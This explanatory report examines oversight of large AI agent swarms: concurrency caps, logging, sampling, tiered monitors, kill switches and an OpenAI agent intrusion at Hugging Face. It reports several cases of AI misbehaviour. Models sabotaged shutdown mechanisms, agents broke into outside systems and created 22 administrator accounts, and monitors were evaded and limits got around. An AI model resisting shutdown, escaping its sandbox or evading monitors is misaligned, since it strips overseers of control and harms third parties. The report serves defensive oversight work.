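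The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had already adopted a rule against this, the Market Access Rule, in 2010. It requires brokers to check orders automatically before they reach the market, and to block any that exceed a preset credit or capital threshold or that appear to be mistakes. Each broker sets its own thresholds, and its chief executive must certify the controls every year. Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted positions built up, but had not connected that limit to the software that sent the orders. In 2013 it agreed to pay a $12 million penalty in the SEC's first case under the rule.

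A simple limit on orders could have prevented most of the loss. If Knight's system had allowed 100 market orders for each customer order, which is generous, it would have stopped after about 21,000 orders instead of 4 million. Since 2018, European Union rules have required trading firms to set a similar limit on how many times an algorithm can repeat a strategy. At that limit, the system must switch itself off until a designated member of staff turns it back on, so nobody has to watch each trade, but a person must decide whether the algorithm continues.

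In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration's rules for small drones allow one person to fly only one at a time without a waiver. The agency has granted waivers for light shows, where one pilot may be responsible for hundreds of drones that follow planned paths over a closed area. In August 2025 it proposed caps on whole fleets for flights beyond the pilot's sight. A package delivery company with the simpler of two types of approval could have up to 100 active drones, and a larger fleet would need closer scrutiny.

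The waivers suggest that the right number depends on how predictable the work is. Running an identical update on 2,000 servers is predictable, a bit like a light show, but having 2,000 agents each investigate a different fault is not.

But agents are harder to count than drones. One agent can issue ten commands at once, and a developer can rewrite ten agents as one agent with a longer list of jobs. A cap on agents would then change how developers describe the work but not what happens to the servers. Stock orders are more like an agent's actions, which a gateway can count however the operator divides the work. Limits on stock orders therefore seem a better model than limits on drones, although every order to a stock exchange has to pass through a broker, while no single gateway handles everything that agents do.

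### How much a cap slows the work

Ten thousand agents don't work 10,000 times as fast as one. Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”* describes an estimate by Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University, who borrows a formula that economists use for human teams. If N agents share a job, then:

Speed is proportional to N^λ

When λ is 1, doubling the number of agents doubles the speed. The value is lower when agents get in each other's way or duplicate work, which is why economists call λ the "stepping on toes" parameter. Ord puts it between 0.5 and 0.7 for swarms that run on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, about the same as for people.

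The formula gives a rough price for a concurrency cap. The table shows how many times longer a job would take if a cap reduced it from 10,000 agents:

| Agents after the cap | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.6 | λ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 100 | 10 | 16 | 25 |
| 10 | 32 | 63 | 126 |

At a λ of 0.6, a group of 100 agents would have taken about 58 days to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, compared with 88 hours for 10,000. The smaller group would also have used about 84% less computing time, because each agent would have wasted less effort. These figures are only an illustration, since Ord's estimate is for a different model and the formula may not hold over such a wide range.

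Other evidence suggests that the main benefit of large swarms is speed. According to Understanding AI, Anthropic reported in its system card (a report published with a new model) for Claude Opus 5.5 that going from one agent to ten improved results much more than adding agents beyond ten. With two hours to work, 100 agents did far better than 10 or 30, but the smaller groups caught up when given more time.

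Noam Brown of OpenAI said he has no evidence that the Navier–Stokes problem needed 10,000 agents. A thousand might have done nearly as well, but OpenAI hasn't tested this because running so many agents is expensive. Brown mainly credited the underlying model and said he "wouldn't even attribute 10%" of the result to the use of many agents.

Some groups of agents perform worse as they grow. Bug's *Može li biti previše AI agenata?* reports on a study by researchers linked to NTT Research and Harvard, in which each agent saw part of a flag and the group had to agree on the country. Groups of sixteen did best. Smaller groups had too little evidence, and larger ones split into opposing camps. Tom's Hardware's *AI agent swarms unleashed in Minecraft to ‘build a thriving civilization’* describes a less formal test, in which 50 agents had three hours to build a civilisation in the video game Minecraft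 and four of them spent 11 minutes deciding who should be in charge of fertilising one block of wheat.

Understanding AI, however, describes a September 2026 paper from Microsoft Research and the University of California, Berkeley, in which teams beat single agents on some benchmarks even when the single agent had plenty of time and resources. The single agent could not complete one task at all, so a cap of one would rule out some work. The results are weaker evidence against a cap of 100, because even a team of ten could keep most of the advantage.

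Most of the cloud company's tasks, by contrast, don't depend on each other. Clearing one server's disk doesn't interfere with clearing another's, so λ is close to 1 and cutting 2,000 tasks to 200 would make the work take nearly ten times as long. The delay could be dangerous if attackers are exploiting a flaw in a program on every server. The company would want the fix everywhere within the hour, and a cap meant to prevent accidents would leave most of the servers exposed.

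For this sort of work, a rate limit on dangerous actions is a better trade-off than a cap on the number of tasks running at once. The company could let all 2,000 tasks read logs and prepare changes at full speed, and limit only how quickly they delete things or restart servers. Both limits matter less for a mathematics run, where a budget is probably enough as long as the agents are isolated.

### Getting around the limits

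Claude Code's default cap of 20 subagents applies to each session, so a user could run 10,000 by opening 500 sessions, whether on one account or several. Work is often split this way without any intention to evade a limit. If 500 engineers at one company each open a session running 20 subagents, the company has 10,000 agents even though every session is within the cap.

The company could apply a limit across its own sessions by counting at its gateway, which handles every action on its servers, whichever session it came from. An AI provider could count across all of a customer's sessions, but it would need to know who its customers were to catch someone with several accounts, and it couldn't see what they ran elsewhere. Nobody can impose a cap from outside on people who download a model such as Kimi K2.6 and run it on their own computers. Limits on concurrency therefore work well only when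 operators want to govern their own systems.

The services that agents act on can limit how many requests they accept, whoever sends them. But the 39 nearly identical proposals that Hugging Face received came from 39 contributors, so a limit on each account would have let them all through. A limit on the total would have stopped them, but it would have turned away genuine contributors too.

Agents can also respond badly to a limit. In Anthropic's experiment with the job queue, agents that couldn't get in made 2.4 million requests. When Claude Code refuses to start another subagent, the error message includes an instruction not to retry. A limit should always come with an instruction about what to do next, such as waiting for a set time or escalating.

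The other main objection is that numbers are the wrong thing to limit, because one strong agent may be more dangerous than many weak ones. Brown's view of the Navier–Stokes result supports this. If the model deserved more than 90% of the credit for solving the problem, a very capable model might also account for most of the danger in a harmful task. A cap of 100 agents would treat 100 copies of that model the same as 100 copies of a much weaker one. A budget in dollars would distinguish between them only while stronger models cost more to run.

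The objection is right that a cap on the number of copies can't make a dangerous model safe. Only limiting what an agent can reach, or not deploying the model, addresses the harm that a single copy can do. But the number of copies still matters, because 2,000 copies can share a flaw and fail together, and a cap limits how many servers one mistake can affect. A cap also slows the work, which gives people more time to notice that something is going wrong. For example, 100 agents might take two months to do what 10,000 do in four days.

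## Watching many tasks at once

Extra time to notice a problem helps only if someone is watching. *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) reports that in March 2026 an agent inside Meta exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours before anyone caught it. The cloud company's system takes 120,000 actions in that amount of time.

The usual remedy is monitoring, which can mean recording what agents did, detecting that something is wrong, or understanding the problem well enough to decide what to do. Suppose a task deletes a backup. A log records the deletion whether or not anyone reads it, and an automated monitor might flag it within seconds. The engineer who receives the alert still has to find out whether the backup was an old duplicate or the only copy of the customer database.

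A company can buy more storage for its records and more computing power for detection, but understanding mostly takes people's time. The pessimist's argument about human attention therefore applies most strongly to understanding.

### What a useful record contains

A record of the deleted backup might look like this:

| Entry | Example | Why an investigator needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Instance 1377 | All 2,000 tasks may share one model and one login |
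| Model version | The version installed on Monday | Other agents on this version may have the same flaw |
| Started by | Orchestrator 12 | The mistake may be in the orchestrator's brief |
| Acting for | The engineer who asked for a clean-up | The agent used this person's authority |
| Action and settings | Delete backups older than nine days | The engineer had approved 90 days |
| Data affected | Payment records, server 418 | Someone has to work out what is missing |
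| Permission | Scope and approval number | Either a limit failed or it allowed the deletion |

The "started by" entry matters more as systems grow. An investigator can follow it up, through several layers of subagents if necessary, to the instruction that caused the deletion. If orchestrator 12 wrote "nine days" in its brief, the investigator can also use the same entry to list the other 99 subagents that received that brief, perhaps before they have all acted on it.

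The gateway should write these records, because an agent that has misunderstood its task will probably misdescribe it too.

Srikumar and Nguyen argue that logging everything is impractical. In their example, a bank whose agents sign up new clients could not afford to keep and process every model call, reasoning step and message between agents. The bank would also lack much of the data, because other companies hold it and don't share it.

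The storage needed depends heavily on how much detail each record includes. The cloud company's system takes about 526 million actions a year. At 10 kilobytes each, short records of those actions would fill about five terabytes, which fits on one hard drive. Keeping everything the model read before each action could easily take 100 times as much space. The company could keep the short record for every action, and keep the full text only for risky tasks or only for a few weeks.

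Network engineers save money by logging only a sample of traffic. Srikumar and Nguyen cite NetFlow, which can log one packet of internet traffic in every 1,000. That is enough to show traffic patterns, but at the same rate the company would have only a one in 1,000 chance of having recorded the deletion. For agents, it seems better to keep a brief record of every action and sample when deciding what to check.

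### Identifying other people's agents

A company can number its own agents, but outsiders can't interpret those numbers. Reid and colleagues distinguish between systems that one organisation governs, shared environments with agreed rules, and the open internet, where nobody is in charge. A single company has less control in each successive setting. Reid and colleagues list standards for agent identity among the missing infrastructure.

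Some of the technical parts needed for oversight exist. The Model Context Protocol is commonly used to connect agents to tools and data, and the Agent2Agent Protocol lets agents communicate with one another. Products such as Microsoft's Entra Agent ID manage agents' identities within a business. *Law at the Speed of AI* argues that such systems can show that an agent exists and had technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether anyone validly granted its authority.

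For example, a supplier's agent might log in to the cloud company's ordering system with a valid credential and order 200 servers. The login proves that the credential is real, but not that the employee who set up the agent was allowed to spend the money.

*Law at the Speed of AI* proposes an independent registry that ties each AI system to one or more identified people or organisations, a bit like number plates on cars. Software would check the terms of an agent's authority whenever the agent acted, and organisations would admit only registered agents. The proposal has not yet been tested empirically, and its stated limits include participants who stay outside the framework. A service that turned away unregistered agents would also need a way to tell them from people.

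Srikumar and Nguyen want a shared format for records of which model an agent called, which tools it used and what data it accessed. The format would have to specify from the start who may read the records and how long companies keep them, because a detailed log of an agent's work often includes details about customers. Agreement across an industry will take time, but a company can start checking its own records without it.

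### What a small sample finds

The simplest way to check records is to read some of them at random. If a company checks a share *s* of all actions, and a task has taken *k* bad ones, then:

Chance of finding at least one = 1 − (1 − s)ᵏ

With 1% of actions checked, a task with 50 bad actions comes to light about 39% of the time. The table gives the chance for other cases, along with the number of reviewers the cloud company would need on duty at one minute per action:

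| | 1% checked | 5% checked | 10% checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers on duty | 10 | 50 | 100 |
| 1 bad action | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| 10 bad actions | 10% | 40% | 65% |
| 50 bad actions | 39% | 92% | 99% |

Random checks are therefore poor at catching a single disastrous deletion but very good at catching a flaw that many tasks share. If all 2,000 tasks take one bad action each, a 1% sample will contain about 20 of those actions, and the chance that it contains none is about two in a billion. Shared flaws also cause a large system's worst failures, so a small random sample is more useful than the top row of the table suggests. However, reviewers see the bad actions only afterwards, so sampling does not prevent any of the 2,000.

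The formula assumes that reviewers recognise every bad action they see. If they recognise only half, the 39% falls to 22%. Single actions are hard to judge out of context, but with the same effort the company could read only 20 of the 2,000 tasks in full, with a 1% chance of including the bad one. A reasonable compromise is to sample scattered actions and open the full record of any task that looks odd.

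Companies can sample riskier actions at a higher rate. The cloud company might check every deletion of a backup but only one in 1,000 requests to read how full a disk is. Srikumar and Nguyen complain that engineering budgets, rather than risk, now determine what companies monitor.

### Why most alerts are false

An automated monitor can check all 60,000 actions an hour. Suppose one action in 100,000 is harmful, and the monitor catches 90% of harmful actions but wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless ones. It would then raise 300 false alerts an hour and about one true alert every two hours, so only about one alert in 560 would be real.

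The general formula is:

Share of alerts that are real = h × c ÷ (h × c + (1 − h) × f)

Here *h* is the share of actions that are harmful, *c* is the share of harmful actions the monitor catches, and *f* is the share of harmless actions it flags.

A reviewer who clears one alert a minute would see a real one about every nine hours, which is less than once a shift. By then, approval fatigue would make it easy to miss. Computer security teams have had this problem for years. Srikumar and Nguyen report that analysts on these teams face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and that 71% of analysts experience burnout.

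Making the monitor more sensitive barely helps. If it caught every harmful action instead of 90%, one alert in 500 would be real. Cutting false alerts to a tenth instead would raise that to about one in 57. The share of real alerts falls as agents become safer. If only one action in a million were harmful, the same monitor would raise about 5,600 alerts for each real one, and its reviewers would have even less reason to take an alert seriously.

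Good records can reduce the number of decisions people have to make without changing the monitor. If one faulty update sets off 2,000 alerts, software can group them by model version or by the orchestrator that started the tasks, and give the engineer one case to investigate. The decision may still need an expert. In Srikumar and Nguyen's bank example, someone has to judge whether an agent's decision to turn down a client was defensible or discriminatory.

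### Cheap checks first

A monitor that examines each action carefully uses most of its computation on actions that are plainly harmless. Tiered monitoring avoids this by running a check that needs little computation on every action, and a more intensive check only on the actions the first one flags. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), which concerns monitors for Google's Gemini models, traces the idea to object-detection software that Viola and Jones described in 2001.

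The best-documented recent example is Anthropic's "constitutional classifiers", AI models that screen chats, not agents' actions, for requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reported that the original system added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. Srikumar and Nguyen write that Anthropic has since cut this overhead to about 1%.

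That reduction comes from Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, who reached it after first making the system more expensive:

| System | Reported change in cost | Approximate overhead |
|---|---|---|
| Separate checks on the question and the answer | (starting point) | 24% |
| One check that reads the answer together with the question | About 50% more | 36% |
| A cheap check on everything, a costly one on about 10% | 5.4 times less | 7% |
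| A nearly free cheap check | Over 40 times less than the single check | 1% |

Only the 24% is a direct measurement of overhead. The other percentages follow from the reported ratios, assuming the older system's overhead had not changed.

Tiering explains only part of the saving. In the version that cost 5.4 times less, switching the costly check to a newer model had already cut the cost to a third. The cheap check cost about a third as much per chat as the costly one, but it ran on every chat, so it accounted for roughly 77% of the total. The big saving came when Cunningham and colleagues replaced the cheap check with a probe, a small calculation on numbers the model already produces while writing its answer. A company that wants cheap monitoring should therefore focus most on the cost of the check that runs on everything.

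The new system also raised fewer false alarms, flagging 0.05% of ordinary traffic, while the original refused 0.38%. At those rates, the cloud company would get 30 false alerts an hour instead of 228.

If the first check, which uses less compute, misses a harmful action, the second check never examines it. If the first catches 95% of harmful actions and the second catches 90% of those, together they catch about 86%. Cunningham and colleagues reduced such misses by making the first check oversensitive, which was workable because a false alarm at that stage led only to the second check.

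It is unclear how well these results carry over to agents. A dangerous chat usually contains some evidence of the danger, but a command that deletes the wrong backup can look exactly like one that deletes the right one. Even with chats, people trying to defeat the check found serious gaps less than half as often per attempt when it read each answer together with the question. An agent's monitor might need to read the original brief, the task's history and a list of live servers, and doing that for 60,000 actions an hour would take a lot of computing power.

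A monitor that checks actions one at a time would miss harm that comes only from their combined effect, such as 2,000 simultaneous restarts. A simple counter would catch that using almost no computing power.

### Using AI to watch AI

In September 2026, Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts of its models' work. Claude models had broken into real outside systems during security tests, and the company wanted to know whether there were more cases. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a two-stage search. The first stage scanned for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 2%. Claude then reviewed those and found the four incidents that Anthropic already knew about and no others as serious.

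A person spending one minute on each transcript would have needed more than 70 years of full-time work for the second stage alone. AI monitors don't have this problem because their capacity grows with computing power, as does the number of actions. An operator that doubles its tasks can double its monitors, and monitoring remains about the same share of the total cost.

But Claude was reviewing Claude's work, and a monitor is more likely to repeat an agent's mistake if both run on the same model. For example, if an agent deletes a live database because its name ends in "test", a monitor that sees the same name may also take it for a test database.

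Tests with planted dangers can overstate how well an automated check catches an agent's own mistakes. Anthropic's check for Claude Code blocked 89% of planted commands and missed 11%. When an agent makes a mistake, the action has already passed one model's assessment, so a similar model might well approve more than 11% of such actions.

A second monitor helps less than it seems to, because both monitors can fail for the same reason. If two monitors each miss 10% of harmful actions independently, both will miss only 1%. If 46% of their misses were common-cause failures, Ghanem and Al-Bander's upper estimate, both would miss about 5%.

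Giving the monitor different information may help more than giving it a different model. The cloud company could keep a list of live databases, block the agents from editing the list, and have an ordinary program check every deletion against it. That program can't misread a name the way a language model can, but someone has to keep the list up to date.

Measuring how much a monitor misses is also hard. The monitor in the example above lets through about one harmful action in a million. By the statistical rule for clean records, people would have to check three million unflagged actions and find nothing wrong to be 95% confident that the rate was no higher. This would take the company's ten reviewers about seven months, working around the clock. Planting test cases is much faster, so operators will probably rely on it despite its weakness.

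### How well AI companies watch their own agents

Outsiders have learned the most about Anthropic. Its *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, separates asynchronous monitoring, which doesn't hold up an agent's work, from measures that block actions. The report rates the risk of harm in high-stakes settings from misaligned models, which pursue something their developers didn't intend, as "low", up from "very low" previously.

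METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, reviewed that part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote that the "low" rating was probably right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

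Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could judge the company's argument but could not measure how much its monitors miss. Anthropic also had the right to veto publication, but it made no redactions, and METR says its conclusions did not change. If anything, the veto makes the criticism more believable, since Anthropic could have blocked it.

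METR has also tested the monitors directly. According to its *June 2026 progress report* (2026), a researcher working inside Anthropic got past them with modest effort, but would have been caught almost immediately if the monitors had also covered the researcher's notes. A model's visible reasoning is the closest equivalent to such notes, and the UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without it.

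Several known lapses occurred because monitoring did not cover the relevant activity. Anthropic's first search for security incidents covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a set that contained the fourth incident, which dated from January. The company found the missing transcripts only in August, while gathering material to share with METR. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary by a security blogger, notes that the company also disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, lists another disclosure, that unmonitored and unrestricted agents had access to sensitive resources.

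More accurate monitors would not have prevented lapses like these. The cloud company could catch some of these lapses by comparing the number of actions its gateway let through with the number its monitor checked. If the gateway passed 60,000 actions and the monitor checked 58,500, about 50 tasks are running unwatched.

Anthropic's lapses are public partly because it has disclosed more than it had to, so they don't show that it monitors its agents worse than its competitors do. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot exercise, covered agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Google DeepMind has published a plan for monitoring its internal agents. According to Srikumar and Nguyen, the company expects containing and overseeing them to become increasingly costly.

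### Should operators constrain agents instead of watching them?

Given these difficulties, an operator might prefer to spend its money on limiting what tasks can do. A task without access to backups can't delete them, even if reviewers are inattentive. Limits also work immediately, while many monitors detect harm only after it has happened.

Srikumar and Nguyen answer that relying on constraints alone means assuming you can predict failures, and that monitoring is for the ones you can't predict. This is only partly right, since narrow access also limits the damage from unpredicted failures. Monitoring can also depend just as much on foresight. Anthropic's search for security incidents began with signs of internet access because the company already knew what it was looking for.

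Their answer works better for harm within the limits, such as a permitted restart at the worst possible moment.

Limits can also fail without anyone knowing. In all four of Anthropic's incidents, the test environment was supposed to have no internet access, but someone had configured it wrongly. The models could therefore reach real systems while their instructions described a simulation. Anthropic learned this by searching its records. An operator that trusted its limits and kept no records would have had little chance of finding out unless a victim complained.

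Using the two approaches together also reduces the work of reviewing alerts. Suppose the cloud company's limits ensure that only 600 of its 60,000 actions an hour can change a live server, and that all the harmful actions are among those 600. The monitor can ignore the rest. With the same error rates as before, it raises three false alerts an hour instead of 300, and about one alert in seven is real instead of one in 560. One engineer could properly investigate each hour's alerts in less than half an hour.

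A real company would not do quite so well. A task that copies customer records to an outside address changes nothing on the servers, so the monitor would have to cover access to sensitive data too. The number of changes may also grow. Between November 2024 and February 2026, tools that take direct action, such as editing files or making payments, rose from 27% to 65% of the tools agents use, according to Srikumar and Nguyen.

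## Stopping, pausing and undoing

An engineer who picks out the one real alert in seven has found a problem but hasn't yet stopped it. Intervening takes four separate abilities, and a company can have some of them without the others:

- People notice the harm in time.
- Someone has the authority to stop the work.
- The stop reaches the right tasks.
- People can undo what those tasks have already done.

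Carlucci and colleagues define loss of control inside an AI company as the point where people can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt an AI system's changes in time to prevent serious harm. An emergency stop button provides only part of that control. In *The Law of Stop*, a legal study of how people halt dangerous machines, Perez (2026) argues that a working stop also needs rules about who may use it and on what evidence.

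Perez had two language models classify 1,213 reported incidents of harm involving AI. In 972 of them, about 80%, nobody stopped the system. In 340 of those cases, a means of stopping it existed but went unused. In the other 632, a stop was possible but something was missing, usually legal authority. Of these 632 cases, 35 involved autonomous systems, and 30 of those lacked the technology instead. But only six of the 30 involved software agents, and half involved vehicles. A database of reported harms also leaves out many cases where someone stopped a system before anything went wrong, so the figures show that a stop can exist and go unused, but they are a poor guide to how often people manage to stop agents.

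### How much happens before a stop

The number of actions a system takes before it stops is its rate of action multiplied by the response time. The cloud company's system takes 10,000 actions during a ten-minute response. The company could halve that number by slowing its tasks from 1,000 to 500 actions a minute or by stopping them within five minutes. If engineers take twice as long to respond at night, the company could run its tasks at half speed then to keep the number of actions the same.

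The ten minutes might include one for the monitor to raise an alert, three for the engineer to see it, five for the engineer to work out what is wrong, and one for the stop to reach every task. At 1,000 actions a minute, a switch that stopped every task instantly would prevent only 1,000 actions, while pausing the tasks before investigating would prevent 5,000.

When an error spreads between tasks, stopping it sooner prevents more bad actions than slowing each task down. If the number of affected tasks doubles every minute, an error that starts in one task reaches 32 tasks in five minutes and about 1,000 in ten. Stopping the system after five minutes instead of ten would cut the number of bad actions by about 97%, compared with 50% from halving the speed of each task.

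Stopping or pausing a system does little to help when a single action does the damage. *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (2025) defines an AI kill switch as something that halts a task in progress before any harmful action is complete. No switch that waited for a person could have done that at PocketOS, where the database was deleted in nine seconds.

### Four kinds of stop

| | What it interrupts | What it can leave half-finished | When it fails |
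|---|---|---|---|
| Stop everything | All 2,000 tasks | Any change in progress, including urgent repairs | People hesitate because it costs so much |
| Stop one job | One orchestrator and all its subagents | That job's changes | Other jobs share the fault |
| Circuit breaker | Whatever the company has tied to a threshold | Changes in progress when it trips | The harm doesn't affect the number it measures |
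| Pause | Each task's next action | Work that other tasks are waiting for | Conditions change before the task resumes |

Stopping everything requires no diagnosis, so it is the best choice when nobody understands what is happening. But if a fault affects 100 of 2,000 tasks, stopping everything also halts the 1,900 healthy ones, and one of those may be repairing the payment page. An engineer who expects to be held responsible for the interruption may wait for more evidence. Perez cites an aviation finding that pilots abandon only about 3% of unstable landing approaches, although the rules require them to do so and try again.

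People may also not think to stop a system. In February 2026, riders at a station near Boston walked past a man caught in an escalator for more than 20 minutes, and none pressed the marked stop button. He later died. The transit authority ran a campaign reminding riders to use the buttons. When the same escalator trapped another person in July, someone pressed the button within about two minutes. Two cases are too few to establish that the campaign made the difference, but it takes little effort to remind engineers that they are allowed to stop the system and to have them practise doing so.

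Stopping one job is less disruptive than stopping the whole system. If orchestrator 12 has told its subagents to delete backups older than nine days, the engineer can stop that orchestrator and its 100 subagents and leave the rest of the system running. The engineer has to stop the orchestrator first, or stop the whole group at once, because an orchestrator whose subagents stop responding may start replacements.

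Stopping tasks by job doesn't work if the fault lies in a model version that every job uses. The company then also needs a way to stop tasks by model version. A company that can't select the right group has to stop more than necessary. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from two of its models. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone.

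#### Circuit breakers

A circuit breaker halts work automatically when some measurement crosses a threshold, as a stock exchange halts trading after a sharp fall. It keeps the work stopped until someone resets it, whereas a rate limit only slows the work. A breaker that acted within a second would let through about 17 of the cloud company's actions instead of 10,000.

The threshold is hard to choose. If the company's ten or so potentially harmful actions a minute arrive independently, a breaker that trips at more than 20 in a minute would halt healthy work about twice a day, and engineers would soon want to disable it. Raising the threshold to 30 would reduce these false alarms to about one in 24 years. That seems well worth letting through only ten more potentially harmful actions before the breaker trips. In practice, such actions arrive in clumps, so the company should set the threshold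 from its own records.

A breaker can also cause trouble when it resets. Agents that kept retrying, as they did in Anthropic's experiment with the job queue, might all send requests at once and trip it again. The gateway could avoid this by reopening for one group of servers at a time.

#### Pausing without losing the work

A pause stops each task before its next action and saves the task's plan, notes and progress. If the alert is false, the task can resume and the company has lost only a few minutes. This makes people more willing to act early, so a pause is probably the best first response to most alerts.

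A paused task still affects other tasks. If the engineer paused 20 tasks while each was restarting a server, those 20 servers would reach the limit on how many can be out of service at once, and no other task could restart a server. A long pause also leaves a task with outdated information. A database that was empty at two o'clock may hold customer orders by six, so a task that was about to delete it should check again before it continues.

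#### Stopping in the right order

Perez compares agents with chemical plants, where an abrupt halt can cause the chemical release it was meant to prevent. Trained operators shut a plant down in a set order, and engineers often design the controls so that a loss of power moves the plant towards a safe state.

Servers need similar care, because a server may not restart if its agent is stopped halfway through an update. The company could give each task a minute to finish or reverse its current step, then cut off any task that hadn't done so. It should immediately cut off any agent that appears to be attacking something.

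Stopping the agent may not repair the damage it has done. In one of Perez's scenarios, an agent that controls a country's energy supply diverts power from the desalination plants that provide most of its drinking water. Someone halts the agent, but the plants take days to recover and people have no other supply. The cloud company might have customers in a similar position, such as a hospital that keeps its records on the company's servers. The company can safely stop its maintenance agents only for as long as people can do the urgent work themselves.

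### Where the switch acts

A stop shouldn't depend on the agent's cooperation. Perez describes experiments by Schlatter and colleagues in which some models interfered with a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs so they could finish a task. Telling the models to allow the shutdown didn't reliably prevent this, and most resisted more when that instruction was in the developer's standing instructions than in the user's message. The experimenters had designed the tests so that shutdown conflicted with finishing the task. In a benchmark of more realistic and harmless scenarios, models resisted about 16% of the time, a lower rate than for most other types of misbehaviour.

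Agents can also be too obedient. In another case that Perez cites, a stranger changed his display name to the name of an agent's owner. The agent followed his instructions to shut itself down, delete its files and hand over its administrative privileges. The software that stops an agent therefore has to check who is asking, and the agent should not control either the check or the stop.

Operators can build a stop that works whatever the model produces, because the model only produces requests and an ordinary program carries them out. Revoking that program's credentials or cutting its connection stops it from acting.

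Perez lists six places to intervene, and none of them stops everything:

- If the operator stops the model, commands it has already issued may still run.
- If the operator cuts off one tool, the agent's program may try another.
- If the operator shuts down the server that runs the program, someone or something may start it again elsewhere.
- If the provider shuts down the servers that run the model, the agent's program keeps running.
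- Someone could withhold the specialised chips underneath, but current export controls cover buying chips rather than using them.
- Cutting the electricity may damage the logs that investigators need, and it leaves everything the agent did elsewhere in place.

For the cloud company, the best place to start is the gateway, which already handles every change to the servers. The engineer would also need to cancel commands the gateway had passed on, such as a deletion scheduled for midnight.

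Someone who doesn't control an AI agent has fewer ways to stop it. *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* distinguishes internal kill switches, which change the agent itself, from external ones, which work through what the agent reads, such as a web page. A company under attack from someone else's agents could use an external switch without access to the model. But the switch works only if the agents respond to what they read, so the company would also want to block their access to its systems.

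### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

Of the roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that coordinated when they were meant to work separately, about 700 took part in the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. The agents were taking a security test, and OpenAI had several chances to stop it. Its technical report and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* give this chronology:

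| Date | Events |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees agents communicating and using the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, responders trace it to a security test, and on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 4 July | The agents' heavy activity knocks out an internal service |
| 5 July | Responders find that the service is compromised and take it offline |
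| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its security tests |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses a breach |
| 19 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to investigate and begin stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the breach and begins containment |

OpenAI began containment 23 days after the June alert and nine days after the intrusion at Hugging Face began. Forlini notes that OpenAI didn't know about the intrusion for about a week. By then, Hugging Face had detected and stopped it without knowing where it came from.

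Most of the delay was in recognising the problem, so a faster off switch would have made little difference. The June alert may have seemed less serious than it was because agents in a hacking test are supposed to look for weaknesses. OpenAI reports that an internal team had seen some of the agents' improvised communication in May, but that the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents in early July didn't know about it or understand its significance.

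Resuming on 7 July was also a mistake. OpenAI had rebuilt the damaged service and fixed the weaknesses it knew about, but it hadn't understood how the agents were behaving. The agents regained internet access the next day.

Even after 20 July, OpenAI had trouble finding everything it needed to stop. By 23 July, staff had reported that all work using that family of models was shut down, but on 29 July they found and shut down one more version. Responders also had to remove 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created, and began rebuilding the affected systems.

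#### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a new rule for the most severe alerts. If responders can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. This makes pausing the default, whereas in June staff let the test continue because they saw no need to stop it.

OpenAI is also writing clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. It is building tools to halt tests by type of work, type of agent or assigned task, and a system that ends a test if nobody answers an alert. It wants shutdowns for severe problems to eventually be fully automatic.

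The 30-minute rule would be too slow for the cloud company. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of discovering concerning activity, and staff may then take another 30 minutes to decide. In that time, the cloud company's tasks could take up to 60,000 actions. Carlucci and colleagues raised the same concern about a 30-minute monitoring delay in AI companies' public safety plans. The rule suits an isolated test much better, though in July the isolation failed too. A shorter deadline would cause more pauses over false alerts.

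OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but the company used lessons from this incident to improve its monitors, so the claim doesn't show how they would perform on an unfamiliar one. An alert alone also wouldn't have been enough, since people received one on 27 June and let the test continue.

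#### What critics found missing

Forlini points out that OpenAI's report omits the instructions the company gave the agents. OpenAI also asked its outside investigators, METR and Redwood Research, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. That period excludes the decision of 27 June and the response that began on 19 July, so the public depends on OpenAI's own account of how its staff handled the alerts.

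According to Mother Jones, the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the incident, to analyse the records, because doing so by hand would have been "completely infeasible" in the time they had. They didn't notice the model lying, but they weren't confident that they would have noticed if it had lied.

The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* says that Europe's reporting rules may not cover the internal model that did most of the work. OpenAI has acknowledged that some early signs should have led to an earlier response, and says it is still reviewing the practices that shaped its decisions.

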